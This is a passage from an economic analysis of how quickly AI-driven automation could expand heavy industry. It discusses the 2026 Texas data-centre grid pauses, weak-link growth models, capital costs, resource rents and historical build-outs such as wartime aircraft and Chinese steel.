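On 3 August 2026 the governor of Texas halted much of this process by letter. He told the utility commission and ERCOT to audit every data centre seeking a connection "before any additional data centers are approved to move forward" (Abbott, 2026). The audit covers power and water use, tax breaks, ownership and effects on neighbours. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that only 28 of 377 data-centre firms had replied to an earlier survey about water and power.

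ERCOT responded the same day by pausing Batch Zero and no longer approving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more to switch on. Batch Zero also includes large industrial plants, so a steelworks that had applied also had its study interrupted, even though the letter was about data centres. ERCOT also planned to question data centres between 25 and 75 MW, but these were never part of the batch.

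During the pause, a company could keep building while it waited for a connection. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) stresses that the pause was not a moratorium on development. According to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), it appeared to exempt projects in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, as well as sites that generate all their own power and never connect to the grid.

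On 21 September, Abbott also asked the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. This second pause lasted eight weeks. On Friday 13 November, his office told the agency that ERCOT had gathered the information on community effects, and by Monday the agency was issuing permits again. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that the first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project.

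As of 28 November, National Law Review knew of no public notice lifting the separate pause on grid connections. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to the utility commission on 17 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised her own moratorium after she takes office in January. A forecaster in August could have calculated how long a substation takes to build, but could not have predicted this sequence of events. New York had already imposed a one-year halt on similar projects in July.

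### Ways round the queue, and what they cost

Many developers avoid the grid by generating power on site. Kern (2026) observes in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* that the Texas projects actually under construction tend to have their own power and a committed customer. For example, a Chevron power plant will supply Microsoft without using the grid. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, the developers had delivered six of eight buildings by September 2026, with an estimated capacity of 618 MW.

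Generating power on site replaces the wait for a grid connection with a wait for equipment. A developer who orders a large gas turbine from GE Vernova today is mostly choosing among delivery slots in 2030, 2031 and 2032, at prices 10–20% above those at the end of 2025. Buying a used turbine can shorten the wait for one project, but it doesn't increase the total number of turbines, and the used ones would soon run out if the whole industry tried to grow at once.

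Texas offers two ways to connect sooner while staying on the grid. A customer with its own generators can reserve less transmission capacity. A customer can also start before all the upgrades are finished if it lets ERCOT reduce its power use when nearby lines are full. Batteries make the second option easier. A site that needs 100 MW at all times would need 400 MWh of storage to get through a four-hour cut, plus spare grid capacity to recharge. Batteries of that size wouldn't help during a shortage lasting several days.

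Flexible demand suits some industries better than others. A crushing mill can stop for a few hours if it has a stockpile of crushed ore, but an aluminium smelter's cells can freeze if the power stays off for long. The estimate should therefore include the cost of interruptions as well as the time saved.

Fees can shorten the queue by discouraging speculative applications. Rules that Texas proposed in spring 2026 included a non-refundable charge of $100,000 per MW, according to Mondaq's *ERCOT’s Proposed Batch Zero Process*. A 500 MW project would pay $50 million on top of the cost of its own connection. Under other draft rules, a developer that withdrew would get back only 20% of its remaining security deposit. But such charges also make it harder for a small manufacturer to hold a place in the queue.

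Data-centre developers can afford to pay a lot to avoid delays. At a 10% annual cost of capital, leaving a finished $24 billion project idle for a year costs $2.4 billion. Heavy industry can afford less, because energy already accounts for 30–50% of its costs. A steelmaker bidding against data-centre developers for the same turbines would probably lose. A rapid build-out of AI could therefore delay the expansion of the metals industry, at least until equipment makers can supply both.

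### Moving bulk goods

The number of ships or trains that a build-out needs is

vehicles = yearly tonnage × round-trip time in years / load per vehicle.

Binder's 100-terawatt solar system contains 2,750 million tonnes of iron, about one and a half times the world's yearly steel production. A ship that carries 200,000 tonnes and takes 73 days for a round trip could move a million tonnes a year, so shipping all the iron in one year would take 2,750 ships. If each ship spent two days at the dock per visit, each end of the route would need about 75 berths. Moving the same iron by rail in a year would take 753 trains a day, each carrying 10,000 tonnes. With a train every 20 minutes on each line, the loaded trains alone would fill more than ten lines.

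Shortening the distance helps as much as building more vehicles. If steelworks stood close enough to the solar sites for a ship to make 25 trips a year, 550 ships would be enough. But a new steelworks near the desert would need its own ore, water and power, so planners have to compare the cost of moving finished metal with the cost of moving the inputs.

Delivery time matters more the faster an economy grows. In the one-industry formula above, an economy that would grow at a rate of 1 a year without delays still grows at 0.91 if all its new capital spends 40 days in transit. If the economy doubled every 16 days, it would grow almost sixfold during the same 40-day voyage. Long-distance trade in heavy goods is therefore compatible with yearly doublings, but an economy that doubled in weeks would need to get nearly everything from nearby.

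A large transformer can weigh several hundred tonnes and has to travel mostly in one piece, so a single weak bridge on the route can delay a whole site. At a remote mine, builders may have to finish a road before they can deliver the first heavy machine, and a power line before they can run it. Robots would remove the need for workers' housing and an airstrip, but they would still need electricity and spare parts.

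### Telling a physical delay from one that rules or prices could remove

Delays differ in how much a government decision or a higher payment from the customer could shorten them. The Texas permit pause depended entirely on a government decision, since the agency resumed work one working day after hearing from the governor's office. Lifting the pause on connections could be just as quick, but the lines and power stations needed for 66 GW of new demand would still have to be built.

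A developer can pay extra to get a turbine sooner, but another customer then gets one later. The total wait falls only when manufacturers produce more turbines. A single company's quick purchase is therefore weak evidence of how fast a sector can grow. A better estimate is based on the number of turbines that all factories can deliver each year.

The remaining time goes to construction and processing. Better methods can shorten much of it, as Tesla showed, but some steps have a physical minimum, such as the time a furnace lining needs to heat up without cracking.

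These delays also interact. Suppose a new steel plant needs a transmission line. The grid studies take 15 months, and the line then takes three years to build. Construction of the plant starts on the same day as the studies and takes 18 months. The table shows when both the plant and the line would be ready if robots built ten times as fast, if the government waived the studies, or if both happened.

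| Change | Studies | Line | Plant | Both ready after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 years | 3 years | 1.5 years | 4.25 years |
| Robots build ten times as fast | 1.25 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 1.55 |
| No studies | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

Robots save more time here than the rule change does, but once robots are at work, the studies account for four-fifths of the remaining time. Waiving the studies also has risks, since an overloaded line or an unstable grid could cut off everyone nearby. Doing the studies faster would be safer than skipping them.

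Now suppose the plant also needs a transformer, which is ordered on the first day and takes three years to arrive. The project would then take three years whether it used robots, needed no studies, or both. Finishing sooner would require a transformer already in stock or a manufacturer with spare capacity, and somebody would have had to pay for either one before the steelmaker placed its order.

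## Testing the estimate against economic limits

A physical limit is how fast companies could build if machines did all the work and somebody paid for it. Jones and Tonetti expect production to need people for decades, which is the main reason their forecast is much slower than Binder's. Even after full automation, companies would build at the maximum rate only if they expected sales to cover the cost of the plant.

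### Weak links and the elasticity of substitution

A weak link is an essential production task that improves slowly and so holds back total output. How much it does so depends on how easily producers can substitute something else. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If *σ* is 0.3 and machines become 10% cheaper relative to labour, firms use only about 3% more machines per worker, so machines' share of costs falls. With *σ* above 1, that share would rise, and firms could eventually do without workers.

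Computers fit the first pattern. A chip holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but computers' share of American business income has fallen from around 4.3% in the dot-com era to 3.0%. The studies that Jones and Tonetti cite put *σ* for capital and labour between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 because those studies count moving whole tasks from people to machines as substitution, so *σ* between tasks must be lower.

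Suppose AI made some tasks free. Let *F* be the output of those tasks and *H* the output of all the others. Total output *Y* in this type of model is given by

*Y*<sup>−*q*</sup> = *aF*<sup>−*q*</sup> + *bH*<sup>−*q*</sup>, with *q* = (1 − *σ*)/*σ*,

where *a* and *b* reflect how important each group is. In a competitive market, each group's share of costs equals its share of the right-hand side. If the first group accounts for a share *s*, the second term is therefore (1 − *s*)*Y*<sup>−*q*</sup>. When *F* grows without limit, the first term shrinks to zero and only the second is left, so

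new output / old output = (1/(1 − *s*))<sup>*σ*/(1 − *σ*)</sup>.

At *σ* = 0.5 the exponent is 1 and the ratio is 1/(1 − *s*). Jones (2026) uses this version in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* when he tells a general audience that infinite software would make Americans just 2% richer, because software is 2% of GDP.

The formula assumes that *σ* stays the same however far the economy moves from its present state, and that nobody invests the extra output. It also leaves *H* unchanged, so the people and machines that used to do the newly free tasks do nothing else. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, *H* would grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), and the exponent would rise to 1/(1 − *σ*). The table shows output as a multiple of today's, with and without this move. At *σ* = 0, nothing can replace the remaining tasks.

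| Share of costs that becomes free | Nobody moves, *σ* = 0.3 | Nobody moves, *σ* = 0.5 | Everyone moves, *σ* = 0 | Everyone moves, *σ* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| One-third (all cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 20 | 72 |

Jones seems to have become more pessimistic about substitution since the March 2026 version of the paper. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a calculation from his latest article in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by only 19%. This implies a *σ* of about 0.2 if displaced workers don't move to other tasks.

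Heavy industry, which produces at most about a tenth of world GDP, could change enormously while GDP grew only a little. Even if its products became free and unlimited, the formula with *σ* = 0.3 gives a GDP gain of less than 5%. Jones and Tonetti's forecast therefore differs from Binder's partly because the first is for GDP and the second is for physical output.

### What past automation implies

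To measure how fast machines have taken over work, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research list essential tasks that people could in principle do and estimate the share machines did in each decade. In American private business, that share rose from an estimated 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so the share left to people shrank by about 1.7% a year. In the computer industry, it shrank by 4.2% a year.

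They combined these estimates with official data on output, capital and labour. Total factor productivity, the part of output that more capital and labour cannot explain, grew by 1.2% a year. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. In the model, a firm hands a task to a machine when the machine and the worker cost the same, so productivity rises only afterwards, as the machine keeps improving. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

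These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates, a step that Jones and Tonetti called the key "weak link" in their results in the January version of the paper. If tasks had passed to machines only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

The second half of the paper simulates a future in which research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. In the slower scenario, this cycle continues at the pace of private business since 1950. Jones's May 2026 slides, which show slightly faster growth than the March paper, put incomes in 2060 only 15% above what steady 2% growth would give.

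The slower scenario has three possible endings. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth falls back towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve. If the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, growth rises very gradually towards 19% a year. In the March version, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so the model can't be used to tell early which one the economy is on.

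That 19% is fragile. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback from ideas to output in a single number, Φ. If Φ is below 1 and the population grows at a rate *n*, long-run growth is

Φ*n*/(1 − Φ).

With Φ = 0.95 and *n* = 1%, this gives growth of 19% a year. With Φ = 0.90 it would give 9%, and with Φ above 1, growth accelerates without limit. Small errors in the historical estimates can therefore completely change the eventual outcome, though they hardly affect the next few decades.

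In the fastest scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, and Φ is about 2. Growth passes 7% a year by 2030 and reaches 13% by 2040, when incomes are 3.2 times as high as on the 2% trend. In the March version, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs people. The scenario's dates already don't match events. In Jones's slides it starts in 2020 with growth of 4.7% a year, but according to *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson, 2026), American output per hour grew by only about 1.5% a year through the 2010s, until the pandemic disrupted the figures. It is safer to read the scenario as reaching 13% growth 20 years after machines in general start to improve at the computer industry's pace.

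The model can also show what Binder's pace would require. If capital's share of income stays stable, output per worker grows at roughly

people's own improvement + *x*/(1 − *σ*),

where *x* is the rate at which the share of tasks left to people shrinks. With *σ* = 0.3 and people improving by 0.5% a year, doubling output every year takes an *x* of 0.48. Machines would have to take over about 38% of the remaining human tasks each year, compared with less than 2% historically.

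### When a few tasks still need people

A defender of Binder's growth rates could reply that output can grow a great deal before the remaining human tasks limit it. If one task in twenty still needs people and everyone moves to it, output can grow twentyfold before labour runs short, even if nothing can replace that task (fourth column of the table above). At a growth rate of 0.40 a year, roughly what Binder's figures imply for a solar-powered economy with delays, this would take seven and a half years. If machines took over half of the remaining work during that time, the limit would rise to fortyfold.

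The calculation assumes that anyone can do the remaining task. If that task is rewiring old factories and training an electrician takes four years, a shortage of electricians can limit growth well before output has grown twentyfold. Adding people also can't speed up some remaining tasks. Cold Takes' *Weak Point in Most Important Century* gives the example of AI systems that can propose and run experiments but can't get regulatory clearance for them. More applicants would not shorten the wait for clearance.

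Jones and Tonetti's simulation already lets people concentrate on fewer tasks as machines take over the others. Growth in the simulation is slow because people still have so many tasks left to do. They did 19% of all tasks in 2023, and at the historical rate it would take 79 years for that share to fall to 5%. If the share fell by 4% a year, close to the rate in the computer industry, it would take 33 years. Binder's calculation covers only the period after the share reaches zero.

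The two sides therefore differ mainly over whether AI will take over the remaining tasks gradually, as earlier machines did, or nearly all at once. As Growiec explains in *Automation, Partial and Full*, this matters because partial automation makes the remaining human work more valuable, and the scarcity of that work limits growth. Full automation removes this limit because machines then replace people instead of complementing them.

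The blogger Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% growth by 2040 because robots that can do general labour should arrive around 2030. The blogger objects that the data in the Jones and Tonetti paper end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can learn many kinds of task. The blogger also cites measurements by the research group METR, which show rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and claims that the pattern will extend to physical work, which is the least certain step in the argument. Jones counters with self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 robot race that made them look close.

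Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the structure of the January version. New ideas in the model improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, while in reality companies would direct research at whichever task was holding them back. The model also leaves out AI that improves AI and digital workers whose numbers can grow with investment. Jones supports part of the first criticism in his slides, where he notes that weak links earn high returns, which is why inventors would target them. But inventors have had this incentive all along, and the tasks left to people have still shrunk by only 1.7% a year since 1950. The past is therefore a poor guide only if AI makes the hard tasks easier to automate, since a higher reward for automating them isn't enough.

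*Comment on Barnett (2025)*, an essay that extends a model of remote and on-site work, argues that the present-day overall elasticity between the two doesn't show whether a bottleneck exists. Better remote planning can replace some work on a building site today by preventing mistakes, but even with perfect planning, a person or machine still has to connect the pipes.

For heavy industry, only the weak links in its own supply chain matter. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for decades, including running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building. Relying on people to run kindergartens could hold back GDP growth without delaying any steelworks, but relying on them for rewiring could stop a factory conversion. A forecaster should therefore list the human tasks in mining, construction, maintenance and transport separately, and estimate when machines could do each.

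### Who would buy the output

Lower prices alone would not raise demand for bulk materials tenfold. Suppose automation halves the price of cement and every 1% price cut raises purchases by about 0.5%. Sales would then rise by only about 40%. A tenfold increase would require far more construction, and in an economy growing near its maximum rate, most of that construction would be new factories, power plants and mines.

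This makes demand depend on what investors expect. If an industry's capital stock grows by 40% a year and 5% of it wears out, the industry orders new plant worth 45% of its stock each year. If growth slowed to 20%, orders would fall to 25% of the stock, a drop of 44%, even though the industry would still be growing quickly by ordinary standards. Machine builders would have to survive such drops, so they have another reason to expand cautiously.

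Households' ability to buy the final products would also change. Labour currently receives about two-thirds of GDP. If machines did everything, that income would go to the owners of machines, land and other assets, and consumption would depend on how much they spent and how much governments taxed and redistributed. Jones argues that a world in which AI changes everything would have an enormous income to share out, and that rich countries already redistribute a good deal, but he is less sure about the transition. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* raised the case of people who move to worse jobs and then cannot repay or refinance their debts. Widespread defaults could weaken the banks that lend to heavy industry before the new income had reached anyone.

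Governments could create much of the demand by ordering power plants, housing or weapons. Growth could then continue even if consumer spending were weak, but its pace would depend on budgets and politics.

### Machine prices, interest and early obsolescence

The first sign of an industrial explosion would probably be a rise in machine prices. Suppose a machine costs $100 to build and, with robots operating it, earns $50 a year after running costs. If it lasts 30 years, an investor who requires a 10% return would pay up to $471 for it. Factories can't produce many more machines straight away, so buyers would bid the price far above $100. Prices of copper, steel and electrical equipment would then rise too, because machine builders would want more of them at once.

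High prices help growth by giving machine makers a reason to expand and the money to do it, but they also price out other buyers. A water utility that can't raise its charges still needs pumps, and a country without an automated sector would have to pay the same world prices. As machine production caught up with demand, prices would fall back towards cost.

Interest rates would rise too. Nobody would lend at 10% for long if new machines returned 50%. For a plant with a given lifetime, the yearly income needed to repay its cost with interest is

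cost × *r*/(1 − (1 + *r*)<sup>−*N*</sup>),

where *r* is the interest rate and *N* the number of years the plant earns money. The table applies this to a plant that costs $100.

| Years before the plant becomes obsolete | Yearly income needed at 10% interest | Yearly income needed at 50% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $10.60 | $50.00 |
| 10 | $16.30 | $50.90 |
| 5 | $26.40 | $57.60 |
| 3 | $40.20 | $71.10 |

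At ordinary interest rates, an investor who fears that a better process will make a 30-year plant worthless after five years needs two and a half times as much annual income from it. At 50% interest, the investor needs only 15% more, because income in the distant future has little value. Fear of obsolescence is therefore most likely to delay projects early on, when investors already expect rapid technical change but plants still earn ordinary returns.

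Expected price cuts have a similar effect. If a $100 machine will cost $70 next year, waiting saves $30, plus $10 in interest at a 10% rate. Buying now makes sense only if the machine earns more than about $40 in its first year. Companies could respond by building cheaper plants that wear out sooner, or by signing contracts that require the customer to pay even if the plant becomes obsolete. A government guarantee would also protect the company, but taxpayers would bear the loss.

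High interest rates are especially hard on slow projects. A dollar spent on exploration 16 years before a copper mine opens has to earn back $4.60 at 10% annual interest, but $657 at 50%. Copper buyers might offer enough to justify that exploration if they expected a severe shortage. More likely, investors would choose deposits they could open quickly, even poor ones, over a search for better ore.

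### What owners of land and ore would gain

The price of a metal has to cover costs at the most expensive mine that buyers still need. Owners of better deposits keep the difference between that price and their own costs, which economists call rent. Suppose digging and milling a tonne of ore costs $20. Copper from ore with 0.5% copper then costs $4,000 a tonne, and copper from ore with 0.25% costs $8,000. If demand brings the poorer ore into use, the price has to rise to at least $8,000, and the owner of the richer deposit earns an extra $4,000 a tonne with no change in costs.

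Binder estimates that ore grades would fall that far in an economy five times the present size. Deposit owners may then decide how fast supply grows. If they expect the price of copper to rise faster than the interest they could earn on the proceeds, they make more money by leaving the ore in the ground. Governments may also raise royalties or take over deposits, and investors who expect this will hesitate to open mines in those countries.

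Conversable Economist points out that AI won't create more land or natural resources. The weak-link formula applies to these as well as to labour. Suppose land and natural resources receive 5% of income, their supply is fixed, and all other inputs grow tenfold. With *σ* = 0.5, total output grows 6.9-fold, the share of income going to owners of land and resources rises from 5% to 34%, and their rents grow almost 48-fold. Output cannot exceed 20 times its starting level, however much the other inputs grow. That ceiling would be 3.6 times the starting level with *σ* = 0.3 and 160,000 times with *σ* = 0.8.

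These ceilings suggest that the elasticity still matters after full automation, contrary to Bayesian Investor's argument that it stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Growth then depends on how well producers can replace scarce land and ore, for example with aluminium instead of copper or desert instead of farmland. Studies of capital and labour provide little evidence about that elasticity. Assuming a fixed supply is also too strict for most resources, since higher prices bring poorer ore into use. The physical estimates of ore grades and energy use described earlier are therefore a better guide than any single value of *σ*.

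Rents on building sites could slow growth sooner than a global shortage of land would. A steelworks needs flat ground near a port and a high-capacity power line, and few places have all of these. The owners of such sites can demand much of the profit from a new plant. Negotiations take time, and a single owner who refuses to sell can block a rail line or a pipeline, though in principle a high price only moves money from one owner to another.

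### How fast organisations adopt AI

Even a profitable technology takes time to spread. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will affect the economy only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can change, however quickly its capabilities improve. Companies have to turn an AI model into a reliable product, learn where they can trust it, and reorganise work around it. Electric motors, for instance, brought factories little benefit until owners redesigned the buildings and the flow of work. Regulators and insurers also need time, particularly where mistakes could kill people.

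Research on American companies gives some support to this. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes a study in which Teresa Fort and colleagues examined more than four decades of company data. They found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as they used to, and still turn those ideas into growth about as well. Growth has slowed because of trends common to all firms. The article suggests several possible causes, including slower spread of ideas from the best firms to the rest, slower growth in the labour supply since the 1970s, and large companies using political influence against competitors. If these are the real obstacles, millions of AI researchers could produce many more ideas without adding much growth.

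One reader replied that AI systems can copy what they have learned to one another in seconds, so knowledge should spread much faster than it does between people. That would help a mining company get the skill to run a plant, but it wouldn't settle who is liable for an accident or make managers rebuild the plant.

A stronger reply is that new companies have no old organisation to change. Binder's autonomous sector grows by reinvesting its own output, and Bayesian Investor expects growth to come from companies that set out to automate everything, whatever the rest of the economy does. A steelmaker that started with 1% of world output and doubled every year would match all its competitors combined in less than seven years, even if none of them adopted anything. Its customers would hardly have to change either, since a standard steel beam is the same product whoever makes it. In this respect,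 steel and copper production is easier to automate than hospitals or schools, where the customer is part of the process.

New entrants still need permits, finance and sites, and customers must approve any non-standard material. The companies they threaten may also buy them. The argument that slow organisations will delay change is therefore strongest for existing plants and the agencies that license new ones, and weakest for a well-funded newcomer making a standard product.

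Current data can't yet show whether the slow or the fast view is right, because both futures would begin with heavy spending and little visible effect on output. According to *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), new general-purpose technologies usually become better and cheaper first, firms then invest in them, and measurable gains in national productivity come last.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology companies invested $380 billion in 2025 and were expected to invest about twice as much in 2026. They warn that these companies risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in proportion. If the equipment earns money for five years and investors require a 10% annual return, the 2025 investment must bring in about $100 billion a year after running costs, and the 2026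 investment another $200 billion a year. The true requirement is lower because some of the money goes into longer-lasting buildings and business other than AI.

Such investment shows that some companies are betting on large profits, but not that they will make them. If the profits come, the same investors could finance automated mines and steelworks on a similar scale. Otherwise, lenders will probably demand higher returns from the next capital-intensive AI projects, including the robot factories that an industrial explosion depends on.

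## Comparing the estimate with past build-outs

Binder's method gives an estimated doubling time of about 1.7 years for a fully automated economy running on today's solar technology. No whole economy has come close to that pace, but a few industries have grown that fast or faster for a while. Their records show what such growth required and why it ended.

### Choosing cases and measuring them

The best measure for comparison is annual physical output, in tonnes, ships or gigawatts (GW), because that is what Binder projects. As with mining output earlier, the first and last yearly figures are enough to calculate a doubling time.

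The choice of starting year can greatly change the estimated doubling time. American shipyards delivered only a handful of Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War, in 1941, about 540 in 1942 and 1,240 in 1943. Between 1941 and 1942 output doubled in less than nine weeks on average, but only because it started from almost nothing. Between 1942 and 1943 the doubling time was ten months, which is a better guide to what a working industry can do.

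The cases below all succeeded to some degree, so they can't show how often build-outs fail. Grubler (1995), in *Industrialization as a Historical Phenomenon*, warns that histories of technology focus on successes and omit failures such as sail-powered railways.

| Yearly output | Start | End | Growth per year | Doubling time | What ended the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft | 6,000 (1940) | 96,000 (1944) | 100% | 1 year | The government cut orders |
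| Liberty ships | 540 (1942) | 1,240 (1943) | 130% | 10 months | Fewer sinkings, and a switch to other ships |
| US aluminium | 0.19 million tonnes (1940) | 0.84 million (1943) | 65% | 1.4 years | Supply overtook military needs |
| US steel | 61 million tonnes (1940) | 81 million (1944) | 7% | 10 years | War orders ended |
| French nuclear electricity | 61 TWh (1980) | 224 TWh (1985) | 30% | 2.7 years | Reactors already supplied most of France's electricity |
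| Chinese steel | 130 million tonnes (2000) | 820 million (2013) | 15% | 4.9 years | Construction slowed |
| Chinese cement | 600 million tonnes (2000) | 2,490 million (2014) | 11% | 6.8 years | Construction slowed |
| Solar panels installed worldwide | 50 GW (2015) | 605 GW (2025) | 28% | 2.8 years | New price rules in China, and full grids |
| Storage batteries installed worldwide | 5 GW (2020) | 108 GW (2025) | 85% | 1.1 years | Still growing, by 40% in 2025 |

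The 2025 solar and battery figures are IEA estimates from pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). The rest are rounded production statistics. A separate IEA programme counts 690 GW of new solar in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions hit 690 GW in 2025* (2026). Using that figure shortens the doubling time only to 2.6 years.

Wartime aircraft production matched Binder's fastest estimates for four years, but American steel output rose by only a third in that time. Aircraft and ship builders got their materials largely because the government stopped car production and rationed metal for civilian uses. If every industry doubled at once, there would be no civilian sector of that size to take materials from.

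Aluminium is the closest wartime precedent for a resource-intensive industry, since smelters are large plants that use a lot of electricity. The US government paid for new smelters, and new federal dams on the Columbia River supplied some of the power. Output more than quadrupled in three years, but from less than 0.2 million tonnes. Chinese steel and cement makers started from far higher output and took five to seven years to double it. Even that is fast by historical standards. Grubler estimates that the world's industrial output grew 40-fold over the hundred years to about 1990, doubling roughly every 19 years.

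In most of these cases, growth ended because buyers wanted no more, but demand didn't necessarily set the pace before then. American aircraft makers, for example, had more orders than they could fill for most of the war.

### The S-shaped curve

When a new technology succeeds, its use usually grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The simplest formula for this S-shaped curve is the logistic function,

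*y* = *K*/(1 + e<sup>−*b*(*t* − *m*)</sup>),

where *y* is the level of use at time *t*, *K* is the ceiling, *b* is the early growth rate and *m* is the time at which use reaches half of the ceiling. The growth rate at any moment is *b*(1 − *y*/*K*), so at the halfway point it has already fallen to half of its early value.

Grubler attributes the shape to a feedback loop. Each new user adds to the makers' experience and lets them produce on a larger scale, which lowers the price and attracts more users. Growth stops when the market is full or when people object to the side effects. By then the makers have usually built too much capacity, because they expected growth to continue.

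Early data can be used to estimate *b* but provide very little information about *K*. Suppose a company sells 0.1 million machines a year, and its sales initially double every year. The table compares a market that can absorb 10 million machines a year with one that can absorb 100 million.

| Years from now | Sales with a ceiling of 10 million | Sales with a ceiling of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
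| 3 | 0.75 million | 0.79 million |
| 6 | 3.9 million | 6.0 million |
| 10 | 9.1 million | 51 million |

After three years the two paths differ by 6%, and after ten years they differ more than fivefold. The 6% difference is smaller than the gap between the two counts of solar installations in 2025. (Business Today's *India saved $100 billion on fossil fuel imports in last 15 years* reports that official statistics often miss small solar systems.) Anyone who fits a curve to the first three years therefore has to guess the ceiling.

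A different error is to leave out the slow start, or formative phase. Engineers at Bell Labs made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, but solar power reached 1% of the world's electricity only around 2015. Ten years later it supplied over 8%. A curve that starts at 1% omits six decades of work on the cells, the factories and the first niche markets. Humanoid robots are still in their formative phase.

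Solar power also shows how hard it is to recognise the top of the curve. *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports that the IEA expects total renewable power additions to fall by 11% in 2026, to 733 GW. Chinese developers installed almost 55% less solar capacity in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, after the government replaced fixed electricity prices with auctions. That comparison exaggerates the slowdown because developers had rushed to finish projects before the change, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*.

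In Daily Sabah's *World to add less clean energy capacity for 1st time* (2026), the head of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) mainly blames power grids, which he says have not kept up with new solar and wind farms. In the first half of 2026, China turned away enough clean electricity to supply Mexico for a year. The two explanations are compatible, since a developer who must sell at market prices has less reason to build where the grid is full.

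A shortage of panels can't have caused the dip. More than 90% of Chinese makers of solar components are losing money, and over 70 companies have gone bankrupt since 2024, according to Infobae's *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031* (2026). The binding constraint has moved from making panels to connecting them and selling their power. The losses and bankruptcies look like signs of the overcapacity that Grubler describes at the end of a growth phase. But solar power still has most of the electricity market left to win, so the dip may be only a pause.

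### Learning curves

A learning curve describes how costs fall as producers gain experience. The learning rate *L* is the share by which the cost per unit falls each time the total number ever made doubles. After *d* doublings,

new cost = old cost × (1 − *L*)<sup>*d*</sup>.

Suppose a machine costs $100 once the factory has made 1,000 of them, and the learning rate is 20%. Raising the total to a million takes ten doublings, which cuts the cost to $100 × 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about $11. This would take ten years if the total doubled every year, or 28 years at solar's pace of one doubling every 2.8 years.

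Materials limit the savings. If $20 of the original $100 pays for metal and energy at constant prices, only the other $80 falls, and the machine still costs $29 after a million units. The cost can't drop below $20, however many more the factory makes, unless the design uses less material. Davidson and Hadshar expect robot production to speed up as robots get cheaper, but a cost floor like this would eventually stop that acceleration.

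Costs fall with increasing scale as well as with experience. Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, point out that the usual learning rate, based on total capacity, mixes the effect of making more units with that of making larger ones. Larger plants account for almost three-quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970, and larger factories account for more than a third of the fall in solar panel costs from 2001 to 2012.

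Some technologies, including nuclear power, have a negative learning rate. If costs rose by 10% with each doubling, the $100 machine would cost $259 after ten doublings. Such a technology can still grow quickly if somebody is determined to pay for it. France built its reactors quickly because a state-owned utility ordered them in series and the government backed the programme.

Learning curves are also unreliable when production grows far faster than it has in the past. Solar panels became cheap over decades, so engineers had time to see which designs failed outdoors and to change the next generation. A robot maker that went from a thousand machines to a million in a few months would build nearly all of them before the first thousand had shown any wear.

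### The case for slow transitions

Vaclav Smil, a historian of energy, argues that the world takes generations to change its main energy sources. Coal supplied about 5% of the world's energy around 1840 and reached half around 1900. Oil supplied 5% around 1915, took about 60 years to reach 40%, and never reached half.

Grubler draws a similar conclusion from thousands of studies of how innovations spread. Most innovations of any economic importance took several decades to spread, and large infrastructure took 50 to 100 years. One reason is that important technologies depend on one another. Mass car ownership, for example, required sheet steel, oil refineries, roads, filling stations and factories organised for mass production.

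Grubler's figures for the 1920s show why electric motors at first brought factories little benefit. A steam engine that drove machines through shafts and belts turned 3–8% of its fuel energy into useful work. Factories that replaced the engine with their own electric generator but kept the shafts and belts achieved 3–6%. Efficiency rose to 10–12% only when each machine had its own motor and the power came from a utility. Robots installed in a mine or mill designed for people could likewise bring little benefit at first.

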